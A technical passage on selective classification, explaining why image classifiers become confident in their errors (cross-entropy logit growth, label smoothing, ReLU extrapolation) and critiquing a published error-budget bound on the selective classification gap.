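The AUGRC values come from applying Traub and colleagues' formula to the published accuracies and AUROCs. For ViT-B/32-SAM, the calculation assumes only that the network's AUROC was no higher than 88.5%, the best in the study. That network's AURC is calculated from its accuracy and Cattelan and Silva's normalised value.

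EfficientNet-V2-XL beats ViT-B/32-SAM on accuracy, AURC and AUGRC. At a 2% error rate, however, EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot answer any of the images, while ViT-B/32-SAM can answer more than a third. A team that needed this error rate would therefore pick the worse network if it relied on any of the three metrics. AURC and AUGRC are averages that include high coverages, where EfficientNet-V2-XL makes fewer mistakes because it is more accurate overall.

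Galil and colleagues also looked for the cause of good and bad rankings by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture and training except for one method. Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network, its teacher, helped most. It almost always raised AUROC and usually lowered ECE too. It helped even when the teacher was much worse on both measures than the student became. In one set of experiments, researchers had removed part of a network and used the original as the teacher. The reduced network outperformed the original, but removing parts without distillation brought no such improvement. Galil and colleagues did not establish why distillation works.

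The advantage of the ViTs is just as hard to explain. Only ViTs trained with certain recipes had it. Extra training data doesn't account for it, since one successful recipe used only ImageNet, while a large ViT trained on four billion images had a lower AUROC than ViT-L/16-384. The successful recipes all processed 4,096 images per training step and the others at most 2,048, but the researchers doubted that a factor of two could explain so large a difference.

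Network size had no consistent effect either. The next table gives rank correlations between parameter count and the quality of ranking and calibration. A correlation of 1 means that larger networks in the family always did better than smaller ones, and −1 that they always did worse.

| Family | Networks | Size and ranking (AUROC) | Size and calibration (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
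| XCiT with distillation | 28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Larger XCiTs, a variant of the vision transformer, were better calibrated but ranked their answers worse. In DLA, a convolutional family, the opposite happened. Choosing the best-calibrated XCiT would therefore tend to give one of the worst for abstaining. The figures for small families are less reliable because some included only four networks, few enough that a perfect correlation, positive or negative, arises by chance one time in twelve. The XCiT result is based on 28 networks and is much harder to attribute to chance.

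### From overconfident to underconfident networks

The view that modern networks are overconfident comes largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), that paper found that the convolutional networks of its time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically more confident than their accuracy justified. Many later studies found the same. Overconfidence usually got worse under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the training data.

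Minderer and colleagues (2021) then reported that newer networks, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors and held up better under distribution shift, which suggested that accuracy and calibration were improving together. Neither trend holds for every model family. Across the 523 classifiers, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and either accuracy or size, because strong positive and negative correlations within families cancelled out.

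Hekler and colleagues tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, against three older ones, Swin Transformer, ViT and ResNet. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. However, the newer networks were underconfident rather than overconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores indicated.

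The newer networks' underconfidence made them look better calibrated under shift. Hekler and colleagues tested all six networks on 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet and on two sets of new photographs. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which added to the older networks' overconfidence but offset the newer networks' underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer networks' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped to a level closer to their existing confidence.

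The pattern also did not hold for medical images. On four datasets, ranging from about 800 to more than 110,000 examples, calibration depended on the type of network and not on its generation. Convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a recent network that is underconfident on ImageNet will also be underconfident on medical images.

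Networks that match pictures with text can be underconfident because of the scale of their outputs. CLIP compares a picture with a written description of each class and gives each pair a similarity between −1 and 1. If one of a thousand classes has a similarity 0.1 higher than all the others, applying softmax directly gives that class a probability of only 0.11%. Multiplying the similarities by 100 first would raise it to 95.7%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities from raw CLIP and SigLIP similarities as nearly uniform and corrects them by adjusting the scale. Galil and colleagues, who followed CLIP's published code, found CLIP models well calibrated. The best of them, with an extra layer trained on ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the classifiers in the study.

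An underconfident network can still make confident errors, because an error counts as confident if it ranks high among the network's predictions. An error with a score of 0.6, for example, is a confident error if none of the network's correct answers scores higher.

Moderate confidence may even be a sign of poor ranking. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva found that networks with high maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) tended to rank their answers well, while those with more moderate MSPs tended to rank them badly. One possible reason is that an underconfident network spreads too much probability over classes that have no real chance of being right. Suppose it gives soup 0.50 for one photograph and divides the rest almost evenly among 999 other classes, so that soup has no serious rival. For another photograph, it gives cereal 0.55 and detergent 0.44. Ranking by MSP puts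 the cereal answer higher, even though detergent is almost as probable.

Their measurements of individual networks fit this pattern. VGG16, a design from 2014, had an accuracy of 71.6% and an AUROC of 86.6%. ConvNeXt-Large, from the newer family that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident, had a higher accuracy of 84.4% but a lower AUROC of 82.5%.

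## Why training makes networks confident in their errors

Some causes of overconfidence raise the scores of right and wrong answers alike, which worsens calibration but can leave the ranking, and therefore the coverage at a fixed risk, almost unchanged. Other causes bring the scores of errors closer to those of correct answers. In the simplified model used earlier, they increase q, the share of errors that score like correct answers, and even a small increase can eliminate coverage at low risk. Label smoothing, a popular training method, makes networks less confident overall but also makes their errors harder to reject.

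### Cross-entropy and the growth of logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one training example, this is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class. If the correct class is c, then

L = −log p_c = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_c.

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax value p_k. The second term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. With y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the gradient is

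∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k.

Each training step moves the logits against this gradient. The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 for soup, cereal and detergent had softmax values of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If it shows soup, the gradient is −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so the step raises the soup logit and lowers the other two, even though the network's answer was already right. The gradient is zero only if p_c equals 1, which no finite logits can achieve.

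The simplest way to reduce the loss on a correct answer is to enlarge all the logits. The table shows the effect of doubling and tripling the three logits.

| Logits | MSP | Loss if the photograph shows soup | Loss if it shows cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 2.17 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 4.02 |
| 12, 6, 3 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 6.00 |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss by 0.149 when the answer is right and raises it by 1.85 when it is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if more than about 92.5% of such answers are right. A large network sees the same training examples many times and ends up right on nearly all of them, so the logits grow. On new photographs, perhaps only 84% of such answers would be right, and the original logits would have given about the right confidence.

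This holds for any logits. Multiplying them all by a factor slightly above 1 changes the loss at the rate

(p₁z₁ + … + p_Kz_K) − z_c,

the softmax-weighted average of the logits minus the logit of the correct class. If the correct class has the largest logit, this difference is negative. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits therefore always reduce the loss, and no finite size is best.

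Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the length of its logit vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The average length kept increasing during training, reaching 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

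Logit growth explains a gap between confidence and accuracy better than it explains a gap in coverage. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the size of the difference between the logits, so multiplying all logits by the same positive factor doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Coverage at every risk therefore stays the same, unless the scores become so large that they round to 1 and tie.

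With more than two classes, multiplying every logit by the same factor can change how answers rank by confidence. In the earlier example, soup had a probability of 0.50 and no other class came close, while cereal had 0.55 with detergent close behind. Doubling the logits raises soup to 0.999 and cereal only to 0.61, so soup moves ahead and the ranking improves. Real training also doesn't multiply every logit by the same factor, so logit growth may improve or worsen the ranking, but it has no built-in tendency to favour errors.

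### Fixing the length during training

Wei and colleagues proposed removing the length of the logit vector from the loss. During training, their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its length times a constant τ before applying the softmax. The network can then reduce the loss only by changing the proportions between the logits. For CIFAR-10 they set τ to 0.04, so the softmax is always applied to a vector of length 25. They compared LogitNorm with ordinary training and with a simpler method that penalizes long logit vectors. The last column gives the share of images from six unfamiliar datasets that each network accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

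| Training loss | Average length, CIFAR-10 | Average length, house numbers | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty shortened the logit vectors for familiar and unfamiliar images by about the same proportion, and the network became slightly worse at telling them apart. LogitNorm also shortened the vectors, but three times as much for the house numbers as for the familiar images. Evidently, reducing confidence equally on all images does not help the network distinguish them.

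The calibration results support this. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised the ECE from 3.2% to 67% because the network's confidence fell far below its accuracy. Logits of length 1.48 over ten classes allow an MSP of at most 35%, while accuracy was about 95%. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the ECE to 0.41%, compared with 0.66% for the ordinary network after the same correction.

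These results don't show that LogitNorm improves selective classification. Wei and colleagues measured calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, and a score that detects unfamiliar images well can be poor at detecting errors on familiar ones. Cross-entropy does make the logits grow on examples already classified correctly, since this follows from the formula and the measurements agree. It is still unclear whether this growth reduces coverage by much.

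### Overconfidence without excess parameters

The argument so far applies only to networks large enough to classify their training examples almost perfectly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that overconfidence can arise without such a network. The paper studies logistic regression, a two-class classifier with one weight per input feature. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the total t into a probability, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

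The setting is favourable to the classifier. A logistic model generates the labels, so the right weights exist, and there are many more training examples (n) than weights (d). The classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss without regularisation. When n and d both grow while d/n stays at a small fixed value, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every stated probability between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

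It has two sources, which are visible in the formula they derive. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the fitted weights, θ the angle between them and Z a standard normal variable. When the classifier states a probability p, the true probability is the average over Z of

σ( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ sin θ · Z ).

The fitted weights are too long, which makes the factor in front of σ⁻¹(p) smaller than 1 and moves the true probability closer to one half. They also point in a slightly wrong direction, so inputs with the same stated probability have different true probabilities. Because σ flattens out at the top, this variation lowers some true probabilities more than it raises others. If the true weights have length 1 and there are 100 examples per weight, about 88.7% of the answers with a stated probability of 90% are right.

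Of these errors, only the wrong direction affects coverage, because it gives some inputs higher scores than others that are more likely to be classified correctly. Excess length inflates every score but leaves the order of answers unchanged. The theorem does not separate the two effects, since it concerns calibration.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, and simulations with only 100 weights matched its predictions closely. Bai and colleagues also trained a five-class version on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each, and it was overconfident on the real labels too. They found that the classifier is underconfident if a specially constructed function replaces σ, but only for stated probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. Their result depends on d growing with n. If the number of weights stays fixed as the data grows, classical theory predicts that overconfidence and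 underconfidence are about equally likely.

The theorem shows that a model can be overconfident even if it is unable to memorise its data. It is much weaker evidence about how far memorisation is to blame in deep networks, because it covers small values of d/n, and these networks usually have more parameters than training examples. For example, Bai and colleagues cite a network that had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 72%. We cannot use the theorem to determine how much of that 15-point gap would remain without memorisation.

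### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common way to stop the logits from growing. It takes a share ε of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class. The loss on an example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(9001), or about 9.1, and a larger gap increases the loss.

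Replacing the old target with the new one changes the gradient to

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k + ε(y_k − 1/K).

The last term is the effect of smoothing. Suppose the photograph shows cereal:

- If the network predicts cereal, smoothing adds 0.0999 to the gradient of the top logit, so each training step pushes it down.
- If the network predicts soup, smoothing adds −0.0001 to the gradient of the top logit, so it rises very slightly. The logit for cereal, which should have won, gets the 0.0999 and goes down.

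Smoothing therefore reduces the network's confidence when the network is right, but increases the wrong class's lead over the correct one when the network is wrong. This moves right and wrong answers closer together in the ranking.

*MaxSup* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis from the loss itself. Smoothing adds ε times the difference between the correct logit and the average of all logits, or equivalently, ε/K times the sum of the differences between the correct logit and each other logit. Differences from smaller logits are positive, so reducing the loss shrinks them, as intended. Differences from larger logits, which exist only when the network is wrong, are negative, so reducing the loss makes them more negative. If cereal is correct and the logits are again 4 for soup, 2 for cereal and 1 for detergent, the differences are −2 from soup and 1 from detergent, and a bigger lead for soup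 lowers the added loss.

*MaxSup* calls the harmful part of the loss error amplification and removes it. Removing only that part slightly improved the network's accuracy, but this does not establish that the remaining errors rank any lower in confidence.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) extends the gradient argument to inputs whose labels are uncertain. If an answer has probability P of being wrong, the average downward push on its top logit is ε(1 − P − 1/K). Suppose two answers have the same score, but one has a 10% chance of being wrong and the other a 60% chance. With the same ε and K as before, the push is 0.0899 for the first and 0.0399 for the second, so the safer answer loses more confidence.

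Smoothing would not harm the ranking if a network matched its targets exactly, because it turns a true probability p into a target of 0.9p + 0.0001, which is higher whenever p is higher. Xia and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks fit some inputs worse than others, and the ranking can suffer where the fit is imperfect. The gradient is exact, but it compares the two losses at the same logits and does not determine where training will end up. The claim that this uneven push causes the poor ranking is therefore well supported but not proven.

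The logits of trained networks provide some evidence for this. If smoothing lowers the top logits of correct answers more than those of wrong ones, wrong answers should have larger top logits than correct answers with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in their smoothed networks on images not used in training. In networks trained with plain cross-entropy, right and wrong answers had similar top logits. They also use this difference to explain why normalising the logits after training, a remedy proposed by Cattelan and Silva, helps smoothed networks but does little for the others.

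### What smoothing costs in coverage

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, on ImageNet from scratch, varying only the amount of label smoothing between runs. The smoothed networks were slightly more accurate when they classified every image, but they soon fell behind the unsmoothed ones as the threshold rose. At a 1% risk limit on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage.

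They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on, and set the threshold so that each network answered 10% of the total.

| Network | ε | Share of photographs answered | Risk on photographs | Sketches answered | Risk on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
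| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 17.0% | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 16.8% | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0 | 21.3% | 1.1% | 559 | 6.3% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0.1 | 20.6% | 1.9% | 859 | 11.9% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0.2 | 19.8% | 2.5% | 1,161 | 13.9% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0.3 | 19.0% | 3.3% | 1,470 | 20.0% |

Photographs and sketches share one threshold, so the photograph columns give a point on each network's ordinary risk-coverage curve for ImageNet. The unsmoothed networks answered a fifth of the photographs with an error rate close to the 1% limit. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, a common setting, the ResNet-50 answered fewer photographs and had nearly twice the error rate. On the sketches, which it fitted less well, the error rate almost tripled.

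The harm grew with the amount of smoothing in both networks, as the gradient formula predicts, because the push is proportional to ε. Smoothing also did harm outside ImageNet. When labeling every pixel in street scenes, the smoothed and plain networks both mislabeled a stretch of pavement as road, but only the smoothed network ranked this error among its most confident answers. When classifying film reviews, a smoothed network made fewer errors but still had a worse AURC. The effect was weaker on two small tables of bank and shopping data, where the tests contained so few errors that the curves were unreliable.

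Label smoothing may explain some of the puzzling results in the study of 523 classifiers. Xia and colleagues found it in the published training code for EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt and Swin Transformer. The first two families include EfficientNet-V2-XL and ConvNeXt-Large, which ranked their answers poorly despite high accuracy. The training recipes differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs. In an apparent counterexample, Galil and colleagues list some of their best vision transformers as trained with label smoothing, although Xia and colleagues could not confirm this in the original papers or the code.

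If smoothing reduces the push on wrong answers, a negative ε should increase it and improve the ranking. Xia and colleagues tried this but couldn't get training to run stably. A negative ε sets the target for each wrong class below zero, which a softmax can't output. The network can therefore keep lowering the loss by driving the logits of wrong classes towards minus infinity, which brings back the original problem of unlimited growth in a worse form.

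### Mixup and misleading features

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. A blend of 70% soup photograph and 30% cereal photograph has a target of 0.7 for soup and 0.3 for cereal. A variant called CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and divides the target similarly. Both change the labels, as smoothing does, so Xia and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

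According to Xia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhu and others observed that mixup can also harm selective classification. Why it does so is still conjecture. Xia and colleagues' gradient argument for label smoothing doesn't carry over directly, because mixup divides the target between the two blended classes, in proportions that vary from blend to blend, instead of spreading part of it over all classes. Many ImageNet recipes combine mixup with smoothing, so it is hard to attribute a downloaded network's poor ranking to either one.

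Confident errors can also arise under plain cross-entropy without any growth in the logits. Suppose 98% of the red packages in the training photographs contain soup, and the network classifies red packages by colour alone. The loss is lowest when the network gives soup a probability of 0.98 for every red package. It then misclassifies the other 2% with the same score as the correct answers. If no other packages score higher, no threshold can bring the risk below 2%, so coverage at 1% risk is zero.

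The network in this example is perfectly calibrated on red packages, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem. But in a shop where 10% of the red packages contain detergent, it would misclassify 10% of them at 98% confidence. The writing on the packages would distinguish detergent from the other product, so a network that used the writing could rank these errors lower in confidence.

This calculation shows what such a feature would do if a network relied on it. The closest experimental evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that confident errors were concentrated in certain groups. The chest-tube shortcut described earlier would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the network used the tube, because a group may be difficult for other reasons.

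### Inputs far from the training data

Networks can also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

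As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some α the input stays in one of them. From then on, the logit of class k is αb_k + a_k, where a_k and b_k are constants. Unless two classes tie for the largest b_k, which almost never happens, the gap between the largest logit and every other logit grows without limit, so the largest softmax value approaches 1.

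Suppose the logits for two classes, soup and cereal, eventually become 3α + 1 and 2α + 4. Their difference is α − 3, so the MSP is 0.88 at α = 5 and 0.999 at α = 10, and it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic at α = 20. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, which delays this but doesn't prevent it. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples. Such a network gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all the training examples.

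The theorem does not strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit and α cannot grow forever. But networks can become highly confident at fairly small values of α. Hein and colleagues started from random noise and increased α until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident. The median α required was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these noise images.

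Real photographs from outside the listed classes also scored high. The same network had an average MSP of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on house numbers, for which no answer could be right. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 78% of the house numbers. If 2% of a system's inputs were images like these house numbers, they would make up about 1.7% of its answers, and the risk would exceed 1% even if the system made no mistakes on familiar images. Standard tests of selective classification would not show this, because they contain only images from the listed classes.

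Hein and colleagues tried to lower this confidence by also training on noise images. For each one, they searched for the nearby image on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability there. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not suffer, and average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. But average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like those in CIFAR-10. A grocery classifier trained this way might reject a picture of static, but would probably still misclassify a new product in familiar-looking packaging with high confidence.

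## Dividing the gap into its causes

Training can make a network confident in its errors, but coverage also falls when the input does not determine the label or when the data change after training. To close the gap, a developer needs to know how much each cause contributes. Rabanser and Papernot name five sources and combine them in a bound they call an "error budget". The bound is false as they state it, and its terms overlap. The gap can be divided exactly, but only into two parts.

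### Accuracy lost at a fixed coverage

Rabanser and Papernot fix the coverage c and ask how much accuracy the ranking costs. A perfect ranking puts all correct answers first. For a classifier with accuracy a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is therefore 1 if c is at most a, and a/c if c is larger. The selective classification gap is

Δ(c) = ideal accuracy at coverage c − accuracy of the answers given at coverage c.

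The grocery classifier labelled seven of ten photographs correctly. When it answers the five with the highest scores, it gets four right, so its accuracy is 80% and the gap from the ideal of 100% is 20 points. When it answers eight, it gets six right and could have got seven, so the gap is 12.5 points.

Accuracy can be plotted against coverage, with one curve for the actual score and another for a perfect ranking. The selective classification gap is the vertical distance between the curves at a chosen coverage, and the coverage gap is the horizontal distance at a chosen accuracy. The table gives both distances from the same points, using the earlier bell-curve model with an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 90%.

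| Permitted risk | Coverage achieved | Ideal coverage | Coverage gap (points) | Selective classification gap at the coverage achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.5% | 80.8% | 52 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 67.7% | 84.2% | 17 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 88.9% | 5 | 5.1 |

The coverage gap is largest in the first row, where the selective classification gap is smallest. As long as a system answers no more than a share a of its inputs, the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the selective classification gap equals the risk. At 1% risk, the gap is one point whether the system answers 5% of its inputs or 75%. An operator with a strict risk limit therefore learns almost nothing from Δ at the operating point and needs the horizontal distance instead.

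Rabanser and Papernot mostly report the average of Δ(c) over all coverages, which is the excess AURC.

### Five sources and a bound

The bound applies to problems with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1, and η_h(x) the probability that the classifier's answer to x is right. Let A be the set of inputs the system accepts at coverage c. Let A* be the equally large set that a perfect estimator of correctness would accept, namely the inputs with the highest η_h. The five sources are:

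- **Label noise.** The term is the mean of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over A. This is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- **Limited capacity.** A network may be too simple to represent the best classifier. The term is the mean of |η_h − η| over A.
- **Wrong ranking.** The term is the mean of η_h over A* minus its mean over A, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
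- **Finite samples.** A test on n inputs measures the gap with some error. The term is C√(log(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- **Optimisation and distribution shift.** Training may stop before it reaches the lowest loss, and the inputs in use may differ from the training data.

According to the theorem, the true gap is at most the sum of the first three terms, and with probability 1 − δ, the gap measured in a test is at most the sum of the first four. Rabanser and Papernot add the fifth term for practical use.

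The sampling term is too coarse for strict risk limits. With 10,000 test inputs and δ = 5%, the proof allows an error of 1.5 points in each average, which is already more than the one-point gap of a system at 1% risk. The proof also assumes that every average covers all 10,000 inputs, but the accuracy of the answers given depends only on the accepted ones. In the first row of the table, about 2,850 inputs would be accepted, and the same formula would allow an error of 2.9 points. The actual sampling error would be much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, because the formula covers the worst case and a risk near 1% varies little.

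### A case in which the bound fails

Suppose a set of photographs shows plain white boxes, 30% of which hold cereal (label 1) and 70% detergent (label 0). A poor classifier labels every box as cereal. Its score is the photograph's brightness, which is unrelated to the box's contents.

The classifier's accuracy is 30%. At a coverage of 30%, a perfect ranking would accept exactly the boxes that hold cereal, so the ideal accuracy is 100%. The answers actually given are right 30% of the time, and the gap is 0.7. For every photograph, η and η_h are both 0.3, which gives these terms:

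| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 1 − max(0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| Limited capacity | \|0.3 − 0.3\| | 0 |
| Wrong ranking | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 |

The terms sum to 0.3, less than half of the gap they should bound. A larger test set would not remove this discrepancy, because the theorem bounds the true gap. The theorem still appears in this form in the revised paper and in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

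Part of the problem is the capacity term, which Rabanser and Papernot intend as a measure of how much worse the classifier is than the best one on the accepted inputs. When the classifier answers 1, η_h equals η, so the term is zero however bad the answer is. When it answers 0, the term is |1 − 2η|, which is largest for inputs whose labels are certain. Even a flawless classifier would therefore get a large capacity term when it answers 0 on such inputs.

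The result even depends on which class is labeled 1. If the boxes, the classifier and its answers stay the same but detergent becomes label 1 and cereal label 0, η becomes 0.7 while η_h stays at 0.3. The capacity term rises to 0.4, and the sum becomes 0.7, which equals the gap.

### An exact division into two parts

Call the mean of η_h over a set of inputs the mean correctness in that set. The mean correctness in A is the accuracy of the answers given, so adding and subtracting the mean correctness in A* gives an identity:

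Δ(c) = (ideal accuracy − mean correctness in A*) + (mean correctness in A* − mean correctness in A).

The first part is the advantage of hindsight, which no score computed from the input can provide. The second part, the ranking loss, is the accuracy the system loses because its score is worse than the best possible one. Neither part can be negative. For the white boxes, the first part is 0.7 and the second is zero, since the system is equally likely to be correct on every photograph.

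In the earlier example, the classifier always got 700 of the 1,000 inputs right, got 200 right with probability one half, and always got 100 wrong. Suppose a score accepts 800 inputs, made up of 680 from the first group, 100 from the second and 20 from the third. The expected number of correct answers is 730, an accuracy of 91.25%. The best score would accept all 700 from the first group and 100 from the second, for an expected accuracy of 93.75%. The 8.75-point gap between the first score and perfect accuracy is therefore 6.25 points of hindsight and 2.5 points of ranking loss.

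The division changes with the coverage. At 70%, the best score would accept only the 700 certain inputs and match the ideal accuracy of 100%. At 90%, it would reject only the 100 hopeless inputs and again match the ideal. The hindsight part is zero at both points but 6.25 points in between. A claim such as "label noise causes most of the gap" is therefore incomplete without a coverage level. The coverage gap at a fixed risk splits the same way, into the distance from ideal to attainable coverage and the distance from attainable to achieved coverage.

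The identity also shows where the proof goes wrong. The proof starts with the same two parts but drops the first, on the grounds that later terms will bound it. It replaces that part with the mean of η_h over A minus the share of correct answers in A, and splits this difference into noise and capacity. The difference is zero in expectation, but the dropped part can be as large as 0.7. The proof also assumes that a classifier with accuracy a must be guaranteed to be right on a share a of inputs. The classifier for the white boxes is a counterexample, since it has an accuracy of 30% but is not guaranteed to be right on any of them.

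The bound would be true if the capacity term were changed slightly, to the mean of max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, which measures what Rabanser and Papernot intend. The noise and capacity terms would then sum to the mean of 1 − η_h over A, which is the risk. The gap cannot exceed the risk, because the ideal accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The repaired bound therefore holds trivially, even without the ranking term.

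The repaired terms still need not add up to the gap. In the example with 800 accepted inputs, noise comes to 6.25 points, capacity to 2.5 and ranking to 2.5, for a total of 11.25 points, while the gap is 8.75. The total is too large because it counts 20 errors twice, under capacity because a better classifier would have avoided them and under ranking because a better score would have rejected them.

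The exact identity has no separate term for capacity. If the input always determines the label, η_h is either 0 or 1, and the hindsight part is zero at every coverage. A weak classifier then makes more errors than a strong one, but the perfect estimator would identify them all, so the whole gap is ranking loss. If the labels are noisy, a better classifier can also reduce the hindsight part. A classifier that answered "detergent" for every white box would be 70% accurate, and its gap at 30% coverage would be 30 points instead of 70.

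### Experiments on noise and capacity

Rabanser and Papernot first varied noise and model capacity on two moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They used four noise levels (0.1, 0.33, 0.66 and 1.5), and the crescents overlap more at higher levels. Their models ranged from logistic regression, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, to a small neural network that can follow the curves. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as noise increased, and the more flexible models came closer to their ideal curves.

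The experiments on noise in real data used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add labels from human annotators to the CIFAR photographs. Plots of accuracy against coverage for the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels showed lower curves for the noisier groups.

The two-moons experiment is the cleaner of the two because the researchers controlled the noise directly. In the other, annotators may disagree about a photograph because it is ambiguous or because some of them looked carelessly at an unusual example whose label is clear. A network might do badly on both kinds of photograph. A lower curve also does not necessarily mean a larger gap, since the ideal accuracy falls too when the classifier makes more mistakes.

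To vary capacity on real images, Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. From smallest to largest, the networks were a plain convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers, ResNet-18, and WideResNet-50. All results are averages over five training runs. On both datasets, the more capable networks came closer to the ideal.

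On CIFAR-100, with MSP as the confidence score, excess AURC fell from 0.086 for the small CNN to 0.033 for ResNet-18. WideResNet-50 reached 0.031, so most of the improvement came with the first step up in size.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better ranking, because excess AURC also depends on accuracy. With a random score, excess AURC equals −a ln a, where a is accuracy. This is 0.347 at 50% accuracy and 0.216 at 75%, so a network could cut its excess AURC by more than a third by raising its accuracy from 50% to 75%, even if its ranking stayed random.

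Rabanser and Papernot regard these results as validating their bound. The results support the view that noise and low capacity go with larger gaps, but they do not test the inequality, because the experiments measured only the gap and not the terms of the bound.

### Calibration and ranking on CIFAR-100

The next experiment compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score on the same three architectures: the MSP, the MSP after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, and an ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* gives the results on CIFAR-100:

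| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small CNN | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
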